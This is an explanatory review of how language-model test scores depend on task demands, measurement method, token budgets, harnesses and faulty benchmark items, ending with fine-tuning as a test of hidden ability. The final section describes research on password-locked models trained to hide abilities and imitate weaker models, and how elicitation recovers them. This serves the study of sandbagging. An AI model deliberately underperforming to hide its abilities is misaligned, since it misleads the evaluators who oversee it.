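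Researchers have also given false-belief stories to language models, where the main worry has been that models succeed without the ability being tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, and the older GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the character would no longer hold the false belief. A badly designed test can also contain hints as well as demands. Words such as "believes" can hint at the answer, and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer test that leaves them out.

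### The demand gap in language models

If task demands affect models as they seem to affect children, they should lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. Hu and Frank (2024) appear to have been the first to test this directly, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They measured each of four abilities in two ways, using 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

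| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap shrink as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflection on trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting wrong one | It tended to, but not significantly |
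| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next and measure the probability of the right one | Measure the probability of that word straight after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes, narrowly (p = 0.046) |

The demand gap is the difference between the two measurements. For tests scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank calculated it in log-odds. A gap measured in percentage points can shrink only because scores are approaching 100%. If a small model scores 60% on the demanding test and 80% on the other, and a large model scores 90% and 96%, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 6, but in log-odds it is 0.98 for both models.

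The Pythia models were an exception, since their gap stayed about the same at every size in the two reasoning tasks and for grammar. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much data as the other models. For grammar, a simpler explanation is that the Pythia and OLMo models barely beat chance at any size when the prompt asked which sentence was more correct, and their scores on the probability test did not change with size either, so the gap stayed about the same.

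The researchers also tested ten saved copies of one model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training. On the analogies, its score at first rose faster when it only had to favour the right option than when it had to write the digits. On word prediction, the direct measurement soon levelled off while the prompted one kept improving. On both tasks, the gap between the two methods shrank significantly during training. The model size or training stage at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on what else the test demands.

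### Probabilities against prompts

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) contrasts asking a model about language with measuring its probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". An evaluator can read these probabilities directly or put the phrase inside a question about which word should come next. The question tests both agreement and the model's ability to report on it.

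Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three kinds of prompt on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score, and the less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Prompted models also did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge. Other researchers had used such failures to argue that language models understand little about language.

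The linguist Roni Katzir objects to separating competence from performance in this way. A person who stumbles over a long sentence can recover with more time, but a language model computes the same probabilities from the same text however long it has. He concludes that a model's failure is a failure of competence. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities after the bare phrase and those after a question about it are different quantities, and only the first directly reflects what the model has learned about agreement. They add that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains solved examples or when the models write out their reasoning first.

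*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on where to put emphasis in a sentence. If someone asks who received the book, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Every model assigned the better sentence the higher probability more often than chance. In small models, comparing probabilities gave higher scores than asking the model which sentence was better, as Hu and Levy would expect, but in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking gave much higher scores.

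Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write emphasised words unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison is noisy. To test this, he replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more under the one that compares probabilities. Direct measurement therefore has a task demand too, that the test sentence should resemble what the model normally writes. Pasternak adds that the two methods may measure different abilities, loosely like speaking and understanding in people. If so, neither score is necessarily the true measure of the model's competence.

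*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) found that comparing sentence probabilities and prompting gave statistically indistinguishable results in three of the four models tested with both methods. For the fourth, a small Gemma 3 model, only the probabilities gave the right answer on 10.4% of the sentence pairs, and only prompting did on 6.9%. But the comparison included only models whose prompted answers stayed fairly consistent when the order of the sentences changed, which excluded the models that have the most trouble with prompts. The gap between the methods should be largest in those models.

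Direct measurement also depends on companies giving access to the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed access to some of the probabilities such studies need.

### Purer or only easier

Hu and Frank argue that reducing a test's demands makes it purer, which is different from making it easier. In an arithmetic test, putting the sums into stories about shopping adds a demand for reading comprehension, so removing the stories makes the test purer. Using smaller numbers makes the test easier because it simplifies the arithmetic itself.

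Many changes reduce a task's demands but also remove part of the ability being tested. The 50 invented programming tasks would demand less if the model only had to pick the working program from two candidates, but it could then pass by spotting a missing bracket, without being able to write either program.

Forced choice can also overstate a model's ability because it compares only the options offered. In one of Hu and Frank's trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Suppose a small model gives $1.50 a probability of 0.2% and $3 a probability of 0.1%. It would pass the forced choice but write the right answer only about once in 500 attempts.

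Something similar happened in the experiment, where the smallest models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one but strongly preferred unusual answers to both. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The gap in this task may therefore have been widest in small models because they did not detect what made the wrong answer tempting, and it would be wrong to credit them with a hidden ability to reflect. This was the only task in which the gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

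The choice of wrong answers can determine whether a forced-choice format raises or lowers a model's score. In a study by West and colleagues, models did better at writing answers than at choosing them. Hu and Frank suggest that the cause may be the wrong options, which the researchers had designed to be especially deceptive.

Evaluators can check whether a test overstates ability by removing the information needed to answer and seeing whether scores fall to chance. Pasternak deleted the context that made one sentence better than the other. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, probably because emphasis falls on some kinds of words more often than others. They scored much higher with the context, so most of their success depended on it. Evaluators can also give the less demanding test to models known to lack the ability. If those models improve as much as the rest, the test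 has become easier but is not a better measure of the ability.

### Texts that models misjudge

Laubrock's study of AI-written German texts looked beyond outputs, which include probabilities. It compared the answers of six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions with what probes could read from the models' internal states. The three sets of texts were chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The models are unlikely to have memorised the human chat messages, which students wrote for the study, or the newspaper articles, which were apparently never online.

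The table gives the sensitivity, d′, of the probes and of two models' answers to the same plain prompt. A value of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means the model tended to favour "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

| Texts | Probes (median of all models) | Gemma 3 12B, base | Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | Qwen3 8B, base | Qwen3 8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
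| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 1.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 | −0.02 |

Across the six models, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. When two more prompt wordings were included, the average drop was 0.29, but only eight combinations showed a drop under all three wordings. Post-training therefore tends to lower d′ across models, but an evaluator could not assume that it does so for any particular model.

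### Why caution cannot push sensitivity below chance

For each text, Laubrock calculated how strongly the model favoured "AI":

s = ln P("AI") − ln P("human").

Sensitivity is √2 × z(A), where A is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher s than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. After post-training, Qwen3 8B's sensitivity of −1.01 on newspaper passages corresponds to an A of 24%.

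Reluctance to answer "AI" lowers every score equally. If it subtracts 2, an AI text at 1.5 drops to −0.5 and a human text at 1.0 drops to −1.0. Both answers change to "human", but the AI text still scores higher, so A and d′ stay the same. An A below 50% means the scores themselves are in the wrong order.

Laubrock's pilot work with commercial models contains examples of both problems. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the chat messages but identified at most 14% of its own as AI-written. But its confidence ratings ranked an AI message above a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt, so a lower criterion would have improved its answers. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings did so in only 20% to 34% of pairs, so lowering its criterion would have produced more false alarms than hits.

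Real models only approximately follow this theory. Laubrock told them that AI texts were either more common or less common, which should change only the criterion, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average. That is too little to explain a value of −1.01, but it could explain part of an average drop of 0.34.

An inverted order doesn't prove that a model recognises AI texts and then reports the opposite. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper passages and applied them to the chat messages, the probes from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models also inverted the order. Features that mark AI writing in one genre can mark human writing in another. The AI-written chat messages relied more on verbs, but most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI there, so they may have applied the same stereotype to every genre.

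### What a probe can show

Probes learn from correctly labelled examples, so a successful probe may have learned the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check, using probes that sort words into nouns, verbs and other classes. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random class, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these classes. Success on this control task has to come from the probe's capacity to memorise. If a probe does much better on the real classes than on the random ones, more of its success is due to the model.

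When Laubrock shuffled the labels of the texts, the probes' performance fell to chance. This guards against some mistakes in the procedure, but it is a weaker check than a control task, because no probe could predict shuffled labels for new texts. Classifiers that only counted words and used no language model provide a more revealing comparison. On the chat messages they reached a d′ of 1.73, above the probes' median of 1.35, so word choice alone carried information about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A model that has read the words contains this information, as a photograph of a cat contains the information that it shows a cat, but this is much less than knowing it.

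Laubrock also tested the models on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the d′ of the models' answers was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could register. Laubrock interprets this as a repair to how the models' answers use information the models already had. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly.

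The perfect probes are weaker evidence than they look. Every statement in this set contained "not", so a statement was true exactly when the city and the country did not belong together. A probe could detect from the model whether they belonged together and learn to reverse the result, so the negation could come from the probe rather than the model. Consistent with this explanation, Laubrock also found that probes trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones in reverse order in both base models, which suggests that the signal those probes responded to did not reflect the negation.

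Training one probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements would be a better test. A match between city and country makes a plain statement true and a negated one false, so a linear probe could not succeed by giving the match a fixed weight. It could succeed only if the model had already combined the match with the negation.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even when a model has combined information itself, its answers may not depend on that information. Researchers can test this by changing the model's internal states. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed particular kinds of information from a model's states and measured the effect on its predictions. How accurately a probe could read the information did not predict how much removing it affected the predictions.

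Laubrock used activation patching, which copies internal states from one version of a model into another while it processes the same prompt. In the Apertus model, d′ on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Halfway through the network, copying the base model's states for the words of the text into the fine-tuned version made almost no difference, but copying its states for the question and answer cue that followed the text raised d′ to 0.41. By that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers, part of the drop in d′ came from the states for the text itself.

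For negated statements, the result depended on the model. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 recovered 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could evidently use a well-encoded negation, but its earlier layers had not supplied one. This supports the suspicion that the probe had done part of the computation itself. In Apertus, copying the states for the statement recovered at most 23% of the improvement, while copying the states after the statement recovered 96% by layer 10. Knowledge that fails to reach the answer is therefore a better description of Apertus than of OLMo 2.

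Patching can produce effects that neither original model shows. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's states after the text into the Apertus base model, d′ on the summaries fell to −0.42, well below its value in either model alone. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that intervening on a single direction in a model's states can also change the answer by a route the model does not normally use.

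Laubrock finally tried to create the split deliberately by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of who had written news articles. With correct labels, d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. With random labels, it stayed near zero on both. Correct labels also lowered d′ on the chat messages to −0.58, although probes could still read their authorship about as well as before. The model's answers on individual chat messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the predictions of a probe trained on news in the base model. The model had learned to use signs of AI authorship that work for news, and it also applied them to chat messages, where they were misleading.

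## Time limits, tools and faulty scoring

The same model can score differently depending on its time limit, the software around it and how its answers are marked. In recent experiments, altering these conditions barely changed some scores and tripled others.

### Larger budgets for the same model

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually limit it by capping the model's tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined what happens when the cap is much higher than usual. The study tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. It also reused results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

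Each run had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and everything the model read or wrote counted towards it. When a run's history grew too long, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if three in a row meant the same thing. On the five main benchmarks, every model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. After each submission, the model was told whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only that its answer had been saved in the other.

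| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain with feedback | Average gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 points | 8.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
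| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large and were less than doubled. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so an average gain of 12 percentage points is about one and a half problems per model. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also differed widely between models.

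### Where the curves level off

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having levelled off if, at the end of the tested range, its score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of 71 security challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

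Two models can level off for opposite reasons. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to get stuck at a low level, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing a high share of the steps.

A level curve also doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2% because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget could not have helped the runs that had already stopped. But when the researchers divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a success in any of them, the average score rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the same change added less than three points.

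### Why a tight budget understates newer models more

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earliest as the token budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. If an old model scored 20% with 1 million tokens and 22% with 10 million, and a new one scored 30% and 50%, the new model's lead would be 10 points in a test with the smaller budget and 28 points with the larger one.

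To find out where such gains come from, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed, and the newly reached tasks tended to be harder. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. A small budget therefore tends to cut off the long, difficult runs in which newer models have improved most.

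The pattern doesn't extend to every way of spending more compute. Newer models gained less from splitting a budget among separate runs, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse that way than in one long run. An evaluator who replaces a single long run with many short ones could still underestimate what newer models can do.

### When feedback supplies part of the answer

Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers and the model has no idea which is right. Its first answer will be right 10% of the time, but with feedback it can try each one and always succeed within ten submissions. The model only has to supply the candidates, because the marker's feedback identifies the right one.

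On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions raised the score by 25 points with feedback and by 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Some of the gain from feedback may reflect legitimate skill, since a model that learns it is wrong can look for its mistake. But the successes on Humanity's Last Exam typically came after a longer series of mostly short answers, which looks more like trying out candidate answers.

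The scoring without feedback was also lenient, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

A test should include feedback if the model will also get it in actual use. A programmer can run the model's code, but a patient asking for a diagnosis usually can't tell the model which of its suggestions is right.

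### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people could solve every game at its launch, while the best model scored 0.37%. The two figures are not on the same scale, because models earn marks for efficiency. The score for each completed level is

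(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Any harness that makes a model repeat its exploration can therefore lower the score sharply, even if the model eventually solves the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that lowered a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from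 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had earlier attributed low scores to the models' inability to fit their observations into a model of the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned how to rotate a container and saw how to dip it in paint, but never combined the two. Poor reasoning could explain this kind of failure, but so could lost memory when the harness deletes the model's reasoning. The harness cannot have made success impossible, though, because Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

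ARC Prize then ran the comparison itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September on the day OpenAI launched the model, gave results for two harnesses on the same non-public games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
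|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about three under the Provider Adapter. An experimenter who had used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters for these games. The Provider Adapter also produced the better result at a lower cost, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

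### Which score describes the model

OpenAI presented 99.9% as Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that this score belongs to an assembled system, whereas the company sells a model. It also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

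According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that allowing these settings can make comparisons between companies less fair.

Trying a harness on games its designers have not seen can show whether the harness supplies the ability. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness evidently contained much of the solution. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games, only a memory that OpenAI's own products also provide. If ability means success under some suitable conditions, the 99.9% is therefore good evidence of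 what Astra can do. The 62.7% shows how well it does when it has to rely on its own notes.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but it doesn't isolate reasoning. ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes for their precision and density, so part of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may come from better note-taking. Both models would score higher with a memory, and the gap between them might change.

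Reporting the best of several runs also distorts scores, but less. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's embargoed draft gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the published page gave it as 99.99%. ARC Prize's figures were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from the maximum-effort run to the high-effort one. That would have raised the score only slightly, but choosing the best of six runs could matter more on a small or noisy test.

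By late November 2026, ARC Prize's results page showed 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Readers should compare such scores with Astra's 62.7% only if they know the harness was the same.

### Harnesses on everyday tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on tasks that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using tools. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before using any tools. Each of five models attempted 139 questions three times with each harness.

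The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where the best harness scored 28 points above the worst. That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. Counting them as wrong penalises the harness for the fault, but leaving them out could favour the affected harnesses if the fault mainly hit difficult questions. The choice matters because Opus completed only about 80% of its runs on the harder questions with the two structured harnesses.

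Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst of the three harnesses was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Even equally good harnesses would show some gap by chance. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two harnesses, and Starace turned reasoning off for every model. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the complete software package matters than that planning does.

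A harness can also change the question a model receives. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, with and without harnesses. One harness, map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, most of which never received the multiple-choice options. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while the other two harnesses changed the average little. The effect of map-reduce also differed between models. On questions about flattering the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19.

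Gringras then asked the same questions directly, in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. Switching to open answers raised or lowered scores on several benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the difference combines the effects of format and scorer.

### Tests that reject right answers

More time and better tools don't help if the scorer marks correct answers wrong. If a share f of the items rejects every correct answer, the highest score a perfect solver can get is

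1 − f.

Some correct answers may pass a faulty item by luck, for example if the tests demand a particular function name and the model happens to choose it. If this happens with probability r, the ceiling is

1 − f(1 − r).

Suppose ten of the 50 invented programming tasks have this fault. A perfect programmer scores 80% without guessing any of the required names, and 82% after guessing one in ten. A model that scores 60% without passing any faulty task has solved 75% of the sound ones. Like the lapse rate in a psychometric function, the faults keep the curve below 100% however able the model is.

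In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly would score at most 83.6%, unless some of its solutions passed the faulty tests by luck. Faulty tests are probably much less common among the other problems, since models usually passed those.

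*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on this benchmark. If it passed none of the faulty problems, it solved about 97% of the rest. A model that scores above 83.6% must have passed some tests that reject correct solutions. It may have done so by luck or by reproducing the stored solutions from memory, since OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

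OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a model could score at most about 70%. This suggests another explanation for the flat curves that McFadyen and colleagues found there. Their six models averaged 67% with one long run and 70% with ten separate ones, so the models may have had few sound tasks left to solve. But the researchers used only 100 of the tasks, and some broken tasks may accept wrong solutions, which raises scores.

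Mathematics benchmarks can have the same problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If each error had caused the scorer to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The real maximum score was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

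### The collapse in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Output limits and faulty items were both central to a dispute about whether reasoning models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested such models on four kinds of puzzle, increasing the size step by step. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

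One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had reached their output limits. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, they could produce one for 15 disks.

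The token limit explains only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, so no model could have written out the 13-disk solution within the limit of 64,000. But accuracy was already close to zero at ten disks, where the solution takes only about 10,000 tokens.

A low error rate per move could explain much of the remaining drop. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete a seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. This would be a weakness in carrying out long procedures, but not an inability to understand the puzzle. The program that Lawsen asked for tests a different ability, because it is a standard textbook exercise that a model can recall without keeping track of a thousand moves.

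The other disputed puzzle involved pairs of people crossing a river under restrictions on who may be left together. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so no answer to those items could be marked correct. But the models also failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they could work through it in stages, so output length was not the only obstacle. They solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but these puzzles require less planning than three pairs with a boat for two. Any solvable puzzle of that size has a boat for at least four, so two pairs can cross and one can return until everyone is across.

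The evidence still supports the claim that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long procedures well before they ran out of room for output. The larger river-crossing puzzles and the tallest Tower of Hanoi puzzles did not measure reasoning, because no model could have passed them.

### Models and settings in published research

Readers of a published test often can't tell which of these problems might affect it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models tested in 12,668 of these papers with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper lagged by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

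That median depends heavily on estimated dates, because most papers didn't say when the tests took place. In the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had an index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful in choosing a model, so the gap for a typical paper could be larger. Either way, the papers tended to test models weaker than the best available.

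Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was turned on. They did not rerun the tests, so their audit cannot show how many reported failures would disappear with a newer model or different settings.

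## Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, for instance on the kind of task it failed. Unlike better tools or larger budgets, it changes the model's parameters. If the model succeeds after a few examples, as in the Swahili case described earlier, it probably had most of the ability already. Continued failure after a lot of training is evidence that the model lacked the ability. Both inferences depend on how the evaluator trains the model.

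### Demonstrations and success signals

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. It requires a person or another model that can already do the task. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the procedure is the same whether the demonstrations show solutions the model sometimes writes itself or a method it has never produced. We therefore can't tell whether the training elicited an ability or taught it just from knowing that an evaluator used supervised fine-tuning.

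Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When an automatic check such as a unit test provides the score, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems, a success rate of 1% gives it about 80 successes to learn from, but at a rate of one in 100,000 there is a 92% chance that it has none.

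### Models with a known hidden ability

When fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, nobody knows exactly what the model could do before. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. The score with the password showed how much ability was hidden, and the researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password.

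Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it took a few hundred demonstrations. One reason is that a four-option answer carries at most two bits of information on average, far less than a whole program, and is easier to memorise.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but stayed below their own level with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. The same could happen whenever a model's hidden ability exceeds that of its demonstrators. The score would rise and level off, and an evaluator might mistake that level for the model's limit.

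Training a model on one hidden ability also restored others. When a model had hidden abilities in both programming and mathematics, training it on demonstrations of one raised its scores on the other. This usually happened even when each area had its own password, although separate passwords hid the abilities less well even before this training. Demonstrations from an area where the researchers had hidden nothing did little to restore the hidden abilities.

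Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that solved very few problems. A model that produced random tokens without the password never improved.

### Hidden by design or naturally faint

A password-locked model has the complete ability and a simple rule for when to use it, so a small change to the parameters may be enough to disable the rule. An ability that is weak without having been deliberately hidden may be incomplete. Baherwani and colleagues examined small models just before the models learned to copy a sequence. These models had many of the necessary parts but could not produce the right attention patterns, so fine-tuning would have to build what was missing.

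Greenblatt and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. They had trained the strong behaviour specifically for each task, which may have made it unusually prominent in the model. They had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one's answers, so even its poor attempts gave reinforcement learning something to reward, whereas an ordinary model might never make a useful attempt.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained tiny networks to apply simple functions to four numbers. Some networks learned the password rule during their original training, and others learned it in later fine-tuning. Those that learned it during original training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still few. This suggests that the earlier results don't depend entirely on adding the lock after the original training. However, both groups had the complete ability, so the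 experiment provides little evidence about weak abilities.

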